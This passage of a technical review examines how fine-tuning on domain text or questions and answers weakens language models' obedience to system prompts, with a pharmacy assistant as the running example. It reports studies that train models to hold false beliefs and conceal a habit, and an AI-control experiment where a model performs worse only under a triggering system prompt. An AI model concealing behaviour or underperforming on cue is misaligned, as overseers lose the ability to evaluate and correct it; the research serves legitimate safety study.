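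D should do less harm than D′, probably because an instruct model tends somewhat towards conversational text and training on raw documents penalises that tendency, so part of D′ reverses R. The base model has no such tendency to remove. The algebra is exact, but it doesn't guarantee how the merged model will behave, because a network's output is not a simple sum of the effects of its weights. D and R could still interfere, and only a test can show whether they do.

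Llama 3 8B Instruct passed 191 of the 541 prompts on strict IFEval, but only 122 after being trained directly on news. With the residual added, the model trained on a billion tokens of news passed 203 (37.52%), and the versions trained on 100 million and 500 million tokens passed 203 and 199. Their lead over the original instruct model is at most 12 prompts, which is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to say that the residual restored instruction-following than that it improved it.

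The residual didn't restore everything. The combined model scored 49.51% on GSM8K under strict scoring, below the 55.42% of the instruct model trained directly, but 73.16% under lenient scoring. On many problems it found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong form. The test prompts contain five worked examples, so deployers who use examples in a system prompt to show a format should test that separately.

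Jindal and colleagues also moved residuals between models. DocChat, a public model fine-tuned from the Llama 3 base to answer questions about documents, rose from 20.89% to 32.90% with the Llama 3 residual and to 39.74% with the Llama 3.1 residual. With Qwen models of 1.5 billion parameters, a residual from a neighbouring version helped much less. Qwen2's base model rose only from 14.05% to 14.23%, while its own instruct version scored 15.71%.

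The method needs the base model and the instruct model made from it, with matching weights, so it cannot be used if the developer released only the instruct model, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. It also does not help a deployer that has only a finished specialised model made by training an instruct model directly, because D′ is already in the weights and adding R again would not remove it.

*Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, a sequel that appeared at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, evaluates the method on Llama and Qwen models with up to a billion tokens of new text and reaches the same conclusion. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), a summary for general readers, Jindal says that conventional instruction tuning takes nearly 2,000 times as much computation. That ratio depends on how much tuning the residual replaces. The 2024 paper's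 estimate for instruction tuning assumed several passes over about 205 billion tokens, which is the scale of a model developer's training. A pharmacy that would otherwise tune on a few thousand conversations saves far less computation. The summary lists two areas of unfinished work: models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and ways to approximate the residual when one of the two models is missing.

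### Training an adapter on the base model

Several groups arrived at this arithmetic separately. *GIFT* (2026) traces it to two methods from 2024, RE-Adapt and Chat Vector, which add the difference between instruct and base weights to a model adapted to a new domain or language. Shadow-FT (2025) instead learns the update on the base model and adds it to the instruct model. By the algebra above, both approaches produce the same weights, I + D. The practical difference is that Shadow-FT's update can be a small LoRA adapter that the deployer loads on top of an unmodified instruct model.

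Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, trained LoRA adapters on about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they trained one adapter on the instruct version and another on the base version, then moved the second to the instruct model. They tested the models on questions about drilling records and scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer.

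The transferred adapter did better than the directly trained one at every checkpoint, for both models. At full strength, the directly trained adapter left both models worse than they were with no adapter.

They also varied the strength of the adapter:

W′ = W₀ + λΔW

W₀ is the instruct model's weights, ΔW the adapter's update, and λ a number from 0.1 to 1. Even the transferred adapters did better below full strength. Qwen scored 68.8% at λ = 1, about the same as with no adapter, and 71.9% at λ = 0.3. Llama scored 63.2% at λ = 1, below the unadapted model, and 68.5% at λ = 0.4. Lowering λ takes no further training, so a deployer can try ten strengths in an afternoon. It also works on an adapter trained directly on the instruct model, so it is worth trying when no base model is available.

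BERTScore doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions, so the study supports the remedy only indirectly. The drop in score at full strength came almost entirely from precision, the share of the model's answer that has a counterpart in the reference. Recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers, barely moved. Answers that continued after addressing the question would produce this pattern, but so would answers in the wrong style.

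Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used IFEval in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, a study of how to give models false beliefs and odd habits for safety research by training them on synthetic documents that describe a fictional state of affairs. They compared training the finished chat model directly with "grafting", which means training an adapter on the base model and adding it to the chat model. They measured capability as an average over knowledge tests, IFEval and tests of tool use. After training on documents, Qwen3-14B lost 3.4 points on this average with grafting and 5.9 with direct training. Llama-3.3-70B lost nearly the same amount either way, 6.0 points with grafting and 6.1 with direct training.

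A later stage then trained the same models on chat transcripts to make them conceal the habit. Qwen's total loss grew to 9.1 points with direct training and 10.8 with grafting, largely because the grafted model scored 9.5 points lower on IFEval. Nutter and colleagues don't establish why. A model that passes its tests after gaining domain knowledge this way may not pass them after further fine-tuning on questions and answers.

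Grafting had a clearer advantage on a behaviour that standard benchmarks don't measure. Directly trained models came to treat invented things as real, including ones the training documents never mentioned. They did so 30 to 46 percentage points more often than grafted models, on a test that included a plausible-sounding fake drug, "tavoxidine". The training documents contained invented companies and people, which a real drug reference does not, so the pharmacy may never see this effect. It can easily check by asking the specialised model about a drug that doesn't exist.

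### When there is no base model

A deployer without a base model can change the form of the training text. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) turns the raw text into short exercises in conversation format. The user's turn might give a sentence with a phrase missing and ask for the phrase, or ask for the facts in a sentence as subject, verb and object. The loss covers only the reply, as in ordinary instruction training, so the model practises answering while it learns the material.

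The study tested two small models on two sets of questions, scoring answers by their overlap with a reference. The most striking drop came from next-token training of all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lowered its score on one set from 34.71 to 0.2. After the exercises, it scored between 35.47 and 36.83. Next-token training caused such a collapse in only one of eight comparisons. On the other set, the same training lowered Llama's score by only 0.11 points, and Qwen3-1.7B's scores changed little on either set. Each figure comes from a single run. Across the whole study, the exercises beat next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. They did much worse in one of the others, where training Llama with LoRA to guess single missing words lowered its score from 34.71 to 28.13, while next-token training with LoRA raised it to 37.19.

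The conversational format helps more often than not and appears to guard against occasional severe failures. Zhang and colleagues tested only whether the models answered questions well, and their exercises have no system prompt with rules to follow. A model could still answer questions but stop doing so in plain English.

*InstructionCP* (Chen, Hwang and Lee) uses a lighter method to teach models a new language, inserting the chat template's tags into the continued pre-training text. It reports that the models keep their conversational ability. The method is appealing for system prompts because they depend on those tags, but ordinary text with tags around it gives the model no rule to follow.

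### Studies that find little forgetting

Two recent studies seem to contradict this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from and found only low to moderate forgetting after continued pre-training on a domain. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained six models on web pages newer than their original data. Each model's average accuracy over thirteen tasks stayed within one percentage point of its starting value.

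Both studies measured knowledge and reasoning. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and counted those that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, correcting for lucky guesses. The thirteen tasks in the other study cover areas such as common sense, science and arithmetic, and none requires a model to follow a format or keep to a rule. Both studies also started continued pre-training from base models, which follow instructions poorly to begin with.

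Jindal and colleagues' results show how both findings can be true of one model. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost a third of its passes on IFEval, while its average over seven common-sense and science scores went from 74.79% to 74.99%. By the standards of the optimistic studies, the model was unharmed, although its score on a harder version of MMLU did fall by about four points. A supplier's statement that its medical model "shows no catastrophic forgetting" usually rests on knowledge tests like these, so it shouldn't reassure a deployer that the model still follows the system prompt.

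When Harmon and colleagues read their models' errors by hand, they found signs that models with continued pre-training on a domain were worse at following constraints, formats and role-specific instructions. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue into computer code. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. This is the only evidence here about roles, and they gave no count of how often the problem occurred.

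Öncel and colleagues count gains and losses separately, which would suit IFEval well. A net loss of 69 prompts means that at least 69 went from pass to fail, and more did if others went from fail to pass. On factual questions, they found many changes in both directions. From 191 pairs of measurements pooled across their runs, they estimate that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for every new one it gained, even where the total rose. Higher learning rates increased both gains and losses, and at the highest rates the losses equaled or exceeded the gains in four of the five models tested.

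They attribute the good retention to the data. Only about 30 to 40% of the addresses in their web crawls were absent from earlier crawls, so the models were partly retraining on old material. Drug monographs or drilling reports would repeat far less of what a model had already seen.

### Mixing in general data

Deployers can deliberately supply that revision by mixing general text into the domain text, a technique called replay. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, tested several amounts with OpenLlama-3B, a base model, and medical text. The original model averaged 36.2% on four medical tests. Training on 50 billion tokens of medical text alone raised that to 37.4%. When 5, 10 or 15 billion of the 50 billion tokens came from the original pre-training data, the averages were 37.5%, 39.5% and 38.7%. The model therefore scored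 highest when a fifth of the tokens were replay, even though this left only 40 billion tokens of medical text.

Their own recipe did better still, at 40.7% with 20 billion tokens. It makes several passes over a smaller set of the most relevant medical text and keeps the proportions of the original data mix. They designed it to address what they call the stability gap, in which medical scores fell over the first 5 billion tokens before recovering. They suspect that the model's general abilities, including instruction-following, become unstable early in training and then settle.

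If that is right, the instruct model in the Llama 3 experiment may have been near its lowest point after a billion tokens of news, and longer training might have restored some obedience. One reason for doubt is that Guo and colleagues attribute the recovery to general knowledge in the medical text, which keeps exercising the old abilities, and medical text contains very few system prompts with obedient replies. They saw the same dip and recovery when they trained on legal and general text, but they infer the role of instruction-following from how much the weights changed in different layers, not from a test of obedience.

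The same doubt applies to replay at larger scale. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* trained Llama-type models on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages and found that replay made learning more stable, without forgetting. Replaying web pages protects what a model learned from web pages, but the mix presumably has to include conversations to protect what the model learned from them.

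In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) combine domain documents with about 326,000 general instruction examples and the preferred replies from another 64,000 pairs during continued pre-training. They also add a loss term that keeps the model close to its original predictions. Suppose the original model gives "paracetamol" a probability of 0.6 and "ibuprofen" 0.2, and the next word in the document is "ibuprofen". The term's target swaps those two values and leaves every other word's probability unchanged, so the model learns the new fact with as little disturbance as possible. Jiang, Li and colleagues report better results on both domain and general tests than from training on documents first and instructions afterwards.

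The recipe strips the role markers from the conversations before mixing them in, which is a drawback for system prompts. The model trains on questions followed by answers, with nothing to separate a deployer's rules from a customer's request. The recipe restores the chat template only in a short final stage of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 5,000 preference pairs.

Replay and the residual can also be combined. *DIPLomA* (Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi) trains a base model on text in a low-resource language, mixes in English text to preserve its existing abilities, and then adds the instruction training as a weight difference. A pharmacy with access to the base model could do the same with drug references and general text. If it had only the instruct model, it would do better to mix in conversations that keep the parent's template and whose replies obey their system prompts. The replies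 matter because Tang and Khanna's models stopped following harmless system prompts after a few hundred examples in which the reply ignored one.

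## What fine-tuning on domain questions and answers does

Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers can weaken instruction following more than continued pre-training on raw text, even though it still trains the model to answer people. The pharmacy could do this kind of fine-tuning with customers' past questions and its pharmacists' replies, formatted in the parent's own chat template. When a Swiss group trained six models on medical questions and answers, four of them lost between 17 and 32 points on IFEval, while Llama 3 lost less than 13 after continued pre-training on a billion tokens of news. The loss varied with the parent and with who wrote the answers, and a medical model that Google built from one of the same parents lost almost nothing, so much of the damage seems avoidable. Nearly all of these measurements again concern format instructions in the user's message.

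Fine-tuning minimises this loss:

L_SFT = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y is the reply and x is everything before it, including any system prompt. Training rewards the model for using a rule in x only if the rule helps to predict y. If the pharmacy's examples have no system prompt, or have replies that would be the same under any system prompt, the model can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring system prompts.

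### Six models and one medical corpus

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned six models on the same 533,888 medical questions and answers. Five of the models are fully open, meaning their developers have published the training data and code as well as the weights. The sixth, Gemma-3-27B, is open-weight only and served as a control. About a third of the questions came from public medical datasets. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the rest, basing them on existing questions, clinical guidelines and clinicians' trickier patient cases. It also wrote every answer. It had eight attempts at each question with a known answer, and the researchers dropped the question if all eight were wrong.

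Each model kept its own chat template, which rules out a template change, the simplest explanation for a loss. The IFEval columns below give strict per-prompt scores in per cent. The next two columns give changes in points on four multiple-choice medical tests and on HealthBench, in which another model marks answers to health questions against physicians' criteria. The last column gives the change in average length of the HealthBench answers.

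| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Multiple choice | HealthBench | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 63.4 | 42.9 | +5.28 | +10.0 | +56% |
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 | 38.6 | +3.32 | +16.1 | +206% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7 | 54.7 | +0.58 | +0.8 | +16% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2 | 41.6 | −0.15 | +15.3 | +220% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2 | 65.6 | +0.17 | +3.5 | +103% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3 | 71.9 | +4.92 | +15.0 | +144% |

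Apertus-70B passed 343 of the 541 IFEval prompts (63.4%) before fine-tuning and 232 (42.9%) after it. A second training run with the same recipe scored 41.4%, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the drop. A single IFEval score has a margin of error of about four points, so OLMo's small gain could be due to chance.

Medical tests did not reveal any of this. On patient cases written by clinicians, a majority vote of three AI judges gave the fine-tuned Apertus-70B an 89.7% win rate against its parent, the best result of the six. A pharmacy that compared candidates only on clinical quality would probably choose this model, even though it had about a third fewer passes on IFEval than its parent. Some of the clinical improvement also came from longer answers. After adjusting for length, four of the six models kept a smaller gain on HealthBench, while EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B scored below their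 parents.

Longer answers would break word limits, so they are an obvious suspect for the IFEval losses too. The table doesn't support this. Gemma's answers grew by only 16% and it lost 20 points, while OLMo's more than doubled in length and it lost nothing. (These are lengths of medical answers. The replies to IFEval prompts may have changed differently.)

It is unclear why OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-22B lost so much less than the other four models. Neither size nor training settings explain the difference. Apertus-70B is larger than both, although in the Apertus and EuroLLM families the larger model did lose less than the smaller one. Gemma had the lowest learning rate of the six, a tenth of that used for Apertus, and still lost 20 points. Gemma also went through the corpus twice, as did OLMo and EuroLLM-22B, while the other three models went through it once.

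One difference is that the OLMo parent was an intermediate checkpoint that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Developers usually follow this with training on preferences or rewards. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 partly because its developers release the checkpoint from before those later stages. If new fine-tuning mostly overwrites what the later stages added, OLMo had little of that to lose. This is a guess from one model, and it doesn't obviously explain why the 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM lost 17.6 points and the 22-billion-parameter version lost 5.5. For now, deployers have to measure the loss because they can't predict it from the parent's name or size.

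MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model built on Gemma-3-27B, scored 73.4% on IFEval, only 1.3 points below its parent, while its medical multiple-choice average was 7.30 points higher. The *MeditronFO* version of the same parent gained 0.58 points on the medical average and lost 20 on IFEval. A model can therefore gain medical knowledge without a large loss in its ability to follow format instructions. Google hasn't published MedGemma's training data or full recipe, so it's unclear which training choice made the difference. MedGemma's answers were also about 10% shorter than its parent's.

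### The teacher's style

When one model is trained on another model's answers, the first is called the student and the second the teacher. The student learns the facts in the teacher's answers and also their layout, length and phrasing, because the loss covers every token of each answer.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked how much this mattered by having a different teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the same questions. They then retrained both Apertus models:

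| IFEval, strict per prompt | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| Trained on gpt-oss-120b's answers | 38.6 | 42.9 |
| Trained on Qwen3.8-27B's answers | 49.5 | 49.7 |

Switching to Qwen3.8 as the teacher recovered about a third of the loss in both models. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either teacher, while the 70-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on multiple choice with Qwen3.8 and slightly better on HealthBench. Qwen3.8's answers were also longer, so training took 68% more steps, which is further evidence that length alone doesn't cause the loss.

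The remaining two-thirds of the loss could come from the questions or from learning any other model's style. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

Fine-tuning can also shorten answers. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model whose replies to IFEval prompts shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Such a model will tend to fail instructions that set a minimum length or ask for several sections. A fine-tuned model seems to match the length of its training answers even when a request calls for a different length.

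Training on answers in a fixed style can make a model worse at following instructions, even when the model wrote the answers itself. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to keep untrusted models in check, used a system prompt to make several models talk like a pirate. They then trained each model on its own pirate replies, with an ordinary system prompt replacing the original. Scores on most tests barely moved, but IFEval scores fell because talking like a pirate breaks some of the constraints that the test checks. Pharmacists' replies have a house style too. If every reply in the training data opens with a greeting and closes with three bullet points, the model may keep doing both after the pharmacy changes its system prompt to ask for a single short paragraph.

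### Narrow prompts

Roughly nine in ten *MeditronFO* examples are multiple-choice questions, based on the researchers' counts for each part of the corpus. The student model is therefore trained on several hundred thousand prompts of this kind, and the right response is nearly always some reasoning followed by the letter of an answer.

There is good evidence that the models learned this pattern. After the medical training, EuroLLM-22B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 31.8% to 48.0%. The share of replies in which the scoring program couldn't find an answer, because they didn't use the expected wording, fell from 40.7% to 2.0%. The score rose mostly because the model had learned the answer format, not because it had gained knowledge. IFEval's instructions are far more varied, so practice on a single format is poor preparation for them.

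The AI control researchers also trained students on other models' replies to Alpaca, a general set of chat requests. Some students became much worse at difficult mathematics, but most kept their IFEval scores, measured on 200 prompts. So learning another model's style doesn't have to damage instruction-following, at least when the requests are varied. The comparison is limited because these experiments used LoRA and different parent models, but it suggests that the narrow range of medical prompts caused part of the *MeditronFO* losses.

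If so, mixing general requests into the domain data should help. The pharmacy could do this easily by having the parent model write the replies. *MeditronFO*'s corpus is entirely medical, so its results can't show whether mixing helps.

### Missing and unchanging system prompts

Suppose the pharmacy trains the model on 20,000 examples that all have the same system prompt. The examples don't show how replies should change when the prompt changes. The model could learn to ignore the system prompt, or it could learn to use its new behaviour only when that exact prompt is present.

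Fine-tuning examples can all end up with the same system message by accident. The Apertus chat template inserts a default message about the model's identity when the deployer supplies no system prompt. If it did so during the medical training, every Apertus example carried that message. Both Apertus models declined sharply, but so did Gemma-3-27B and EuroLLM-9B, so a constant message explains at most part of the decline.

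The AI control researchers showed that a model can tie new behaviour closely to its system prompt. In half of their training examples, the system prompt said only "mode A" and the replies were in the model's own style. In the other half, it said only "mode B" and the replies came from a different, usually weaker, model. When tested after training, the model performed worse in mode B but held up in mode A. It had learned a worse way of working that it used only when the system prompt called for it, so training had not damaged its abilities in general.

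The researchers repeated the experiment, training all the weights instead of using LoRA. Two Qwen students again got worse only in mode B, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama got worse in both modes. The researchers suspect this was because the Llama student had trouble distinguishing its own replies from those of its teacher, a smaller Llama.

The wording of the system prompt therefore matters a good deal when the pharmacy tests its model. If the pharmacy trains with one prompt and then runs IFEval with none, it may see the parent model's old behaviour and conclude that nothing has changed. Rewriting the prompt after launch could also make some of the specialised behaviour disappear.

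The result also suggests that the parent's abilities could be protected by labelling the domain data in the system prompt and mixing in the parent's own replies under other prompts. The experiment measured how well models solved problems, and it showed that old and new behaviour can exist under different prompts. That may not be enough for the pharmacy, which needs a model that can use what it has learned about medicines and obey a new rule in the same reply.

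A more direct way to meet that need is to train on examples in which the reply depends on the system prompt. The pharmacy could include the same ibuprofen question twice, once with a system prompt that forbids giving doses and once with one that allows it, and write a suitable reply for each. The model can then predict both replies well only by using the system prompt. Mu and colleagues used varied system prompts for a similar purpose in their training data, described earlier.

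### Bias between roles

Ordinary instruction training can teach a model to give less weight to text because of the role it appears in. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found this for the user's turn in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, a NeurIPS paper. They hid a sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text, asked models to retrieve it, and counted how many of its keywords appeared in the reply. They tested eight models from five families, each as the base model, the instruct model with its chat template, and the instruct model without it.

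Most instruct models did worse than their base models when the template was on. Removing the template reduced the errors, in some cases to below the base model's level. The models could still find the sentence, but the role markers interfered. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for instance, recalled 92.1% of the keywords with its template and 95.8% without it.

Wang and colleagues then examined attention heads that normally draw heavily on the user's text. With the template on, these heads attended less to the user's turn and more to the assistant's. Manually increasing attention to the user's turn raised Llama-2-13B-Chat to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the drop, but slightly lowered its score on a reading test that requires arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that attention may not explain the whole bias.

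They trace the bias to training examples that a model can answer without reading the supplied text closely, because it already knows the answer. Their remedy starts by scoring how much each reply depends on the user's text:

s(Y) = average over reply tokens y of [ maxₕ Σₓ Attₕ(y, x) ]

One method scores each training example by how strongly the reply attends to the user's messages. For each token of the reply, it adds up each head's attention to the user's tokens and takes the largest total, then averages these totals over the reply. Examples that score above a threshold get a special marker in the user's message. After training, a deployer adds the same marker whenever the supplied text matters. This improved results on four tasks that depend on such text, without lowering general instruction-following.

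Domain questions and answers may well create the same bias against the system prompt, since a pharmacist's answer about drug interactions rarely depends on anything in the system turn. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues studied general instruction training and the user's turn, and their models could still recall most of the hidden sentence. The closest direct evidence is still the context blindness that Tang and Khanna produced with replies that ignored the system prompt. A deployer could find out how many of its training examples depend on the system prompt at all by adapting the score to sum attention over that prompt instead.

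### Penalising departure from the parent

The objective can be changed as well as the data. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared three ways of training four instruct models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. One was plain supervised fine-tuning on all the weights. Another added a penalty for departing from the parent:

L = L_SFT + β · E[ D_KL(π_new ‖ π_parent) ]

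D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token are from the parent's:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log( P(z) / Q(z) )

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how much the disagreement costs.

A larger β preserves more of the parent's caution, but the model learns less of what the pharmacy is trying to teach. Suppose a customer asks about a dose. The parent gives a 90% chance to "Please", which would begin a referral to the pharmacist, and 10% to "Take". In the training data, every reply to such a question begins with "Take". Without a penalty, training pushes the probability of "Take" towards 100%. With β at 0.5, the two terms balance when that probability reaches about 68%. With β at 0.1, they balance above 99.9%, so the penalty has almost no effect.

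Elcock and colleagues tried several values of β on two of the models and recorded changes on 112 measures of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and following instructions:

| β | Average change, in points | Measures that clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

Both increases and decreases count as changes here, and "clearly changed" refers to a statistical test with a margin of five points. As in the small example, the weak penalties had little effect and the strongest halved the average change. The penalty pulls the model back towards its parent on everything, so it also removed some improvements.

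The penalty compares the two models on the training examples, so if those have no system prompts, it doesn't directly preserve how the parent responds to one. The pharmacy could also compute the penalty on a second set of conversations that do have system prompts, though Elcock and colleagues didn't test this.

### Rewards for checkable answers

The third method was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem and a program scores each one. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to each attempt's advantage:

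Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Rᵢ is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores. If four attempts are right and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58.

Across all four models and 15 aspects of behaviour, plain fine-tuning changed scores by an average of 4.96 points and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Of the 60 combinations of model and aspect, 18 clearly changed under plain fine-tuning and three under reinforcement learning. Plain fine-tuning raised scores about as often as it lowered them, so it didn't always make behaviour worse.

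Fine-tuning damaged instruction-following in the case that Elcock and colleagues describe most closely. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems, scored 7.39 points below its parent on IFEval at the first checkpoint they tested and 11.83 points below at the last. Stopping at the first checkpoint would have avoided less than half of that loss and given up some of the new mathematical skill. Some other behaviours, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, got worse early and then partly recovered.

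The comparison between the methods is imperfect. Plain fine-tuning used a learning rate two to four times as high as reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning included a small departure penalty of its own. Each combination of model, method and subject was trained only once.

The subjects were mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. A program can't check most of what a pharmacist writes, but it can check whether a response follows some of the pharmacy's rules, for example by counting words or looking for a number followed by "mg". Training could therefore reward obedience to those parts of the system prompt, even if a person or another model has to judge the medical content.

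### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because the model trains on text it wrote itself. Those replies are already likely under its current weights, so training puts less pressure on it to change its style. This may explain part of reinforcement learning's advantage, although Elcock and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

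Self-distillation applies the same idea without relying on a reward alone. The model answers a question, then a copy of it, acting as the teacher, is given the same question with extra help, such as feedback on what went wrong. For each token of the original answer, the teacher computes the probabilities it would have assigned given this help, and training moves the model towards them. Because the teacher is the same model with more information, there is no foreign style to learn.

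In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of this in which the model first writes an explanation of each failure and keeps a list of lessons for later problems. One of their tasks was to label figures in company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on this task rose from 39.3% to 53.7%, while its IFEval score fell from 82.5% to 80.5%. After training on two other tasks, in programming and simulation, its IFEval score was slightly higher than before. The scores, each averaged over four attempts per prompt, fit a sample of 100 prompts better than the full 541, and with so few prompts a two-point difference could easily be chance.

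This is much less forgetting than in *MeditronFO*, but the financial task also had far fewer training examples, 1,000 compared with more than half a million in *MeditronFO*. It is not known whether self-distillation would still protect instruction-following at that larger scale.

The AI control researchers also found that models trained on their own ordinary replies kept their abilities. A more useful result for a deployer that already has a damaged model is that a small amount of training on the parent's own replies to general chat requests restored most of the mathematical ability that students had lost. This worked less well for the 70-billion-parameter Llama after all its weights had been trained. The researchers measured recovery in mathematics, so it is not yet known whether models regain obedience to a system prompt as easily.

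A pharmacy could use this at two points. Before training, it could have the parent rewrite the pharmacists' replies in its own words, with the system prompt in place, and have a pharmacist check that the rewrites preserve the content. After training, it could add a short final round of training on the parent's replies to conversations with varied system prompts. Both steps depend on the parent following the system prompts, so the pharmacy would have to discard replies that don't follow them.

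### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA preserves instruction-following better than full fine-tuning. Deployers often choose LoRA because it costs less, and many expect the model to forget less because LoRA changes it less.

The clearest result in LoRA's favour comes from BERT, an older model that classifies text. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on a series of tasks and measured how much accuracy it lost on the earlier ones. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9% on average and LoRA lost 0.6%. But full fine-tuning ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA forgot less partly because it had learned less. BERT doesn't follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to chat models.

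*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the opposite on IFEval. It trained Qwen2.5 on text that other models had generated from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score by 3.9 points when one model had written the text and by 10.4 when four had. LoRA lowered it by 11.1 and 14.1 points, respectively. The paper suggests that LoRA adds a few strong new directions to the weight matrices, absent from both the parent and a fully fine-tuned model, and that these interfere with instruction-following. The training text was closer to documents than to conversations, so this case falls somewhere between continued pre-training and the kind of fine-tuning the pharmacy has in mind.

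The losses can also be small. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports two cases in which LoRA training on science questions lowered IFEval scores by 2.1 and 2.9 points. Training settings probably explain some of the variation in losses. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train only a small number of parameters, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings. It caused the most in one of the other three, which used a Qwen model with a small adapter and a high learning rate.

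Which layers get the adapter may matter too. Zhao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's final layers most, and they suspect that it overwrites older abilities there. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on the GSM8K mathematics test with LoRA on the middle layers alone, against about 28% with LoRA on every layer. This result concerns learning a new task, but it gives deployers a reason to test whether the same placement also preserves IFEval scores better.

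LoRA has one practical advantage however much the model forgets. The pharmacy can run the same system prompt tests with the adapter on, off and at reduced strength to measure how much the adapter reduces the model's adherence to the system prompt.

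## How trained defaults weaken a prompted persona

A model can pass format tests and still fail to keep a persona, because a persona often requires a different answer, not just a different layout. For example, a pharmacy's assistant can obey an 80-word limit and still say most of what it would have said anyway. But if the pharmacy has fine-tuned the model on thousands of replies that give doses, then to follow a ban on doses, the model has to leave out what that training made it likely to say.

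Even without domain fine-tuning, a model can follow a system prompt's format instructions far more often than its limits on subject matter. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* reports that Llama-3.1-8B met 71.8% of IFEval's format instructions when they were in the system prompt. When the system prompt limited the model to one field, such as medicine, and told it to decline other subjects, it declined only 17.9% of off-topic questions and 1.4% of those written to trick it into answering.

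### Default collapse and steerability loss

Fine-tuning can change a model's default behavior, and it can also change how much an instruction alters that behavior. If the pharmacy's assistant now gives doses whenever it has no system prompt, its default has changed. The pharmacy can accept this as long as adding "never give doses" to the system prompt still stops it. If the assistant keeps giving doses with that rule in place, it has lost steerability.

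In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured the two changes separately. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite poles of one of six cultural values: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence.

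For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes 12 runs per model. They did this by supervised fine-tuning with GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, and with the open-weight Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4. They also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on Llama. In RLHF, a second model learns from people's preferences to score answers, and training favours answers with high scores. The researchers kept every question about work and family out of the training, along with a third of the others, and tested each model on those in three ways:

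| Test | What the model sees | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The question and its two answers | Choosing the trained pole |
| Steering | The same, with a system prompt that states one pole as a principle to follow | Following the principle for both poles, tested separately |
| Recognition | The same principle, and a request to pick the answer that matches it | Picking correctly for both poles |

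Llama's averages over the 12 runs show how completely steerability can disappear:

| Llama-3.1 | Trained pole by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
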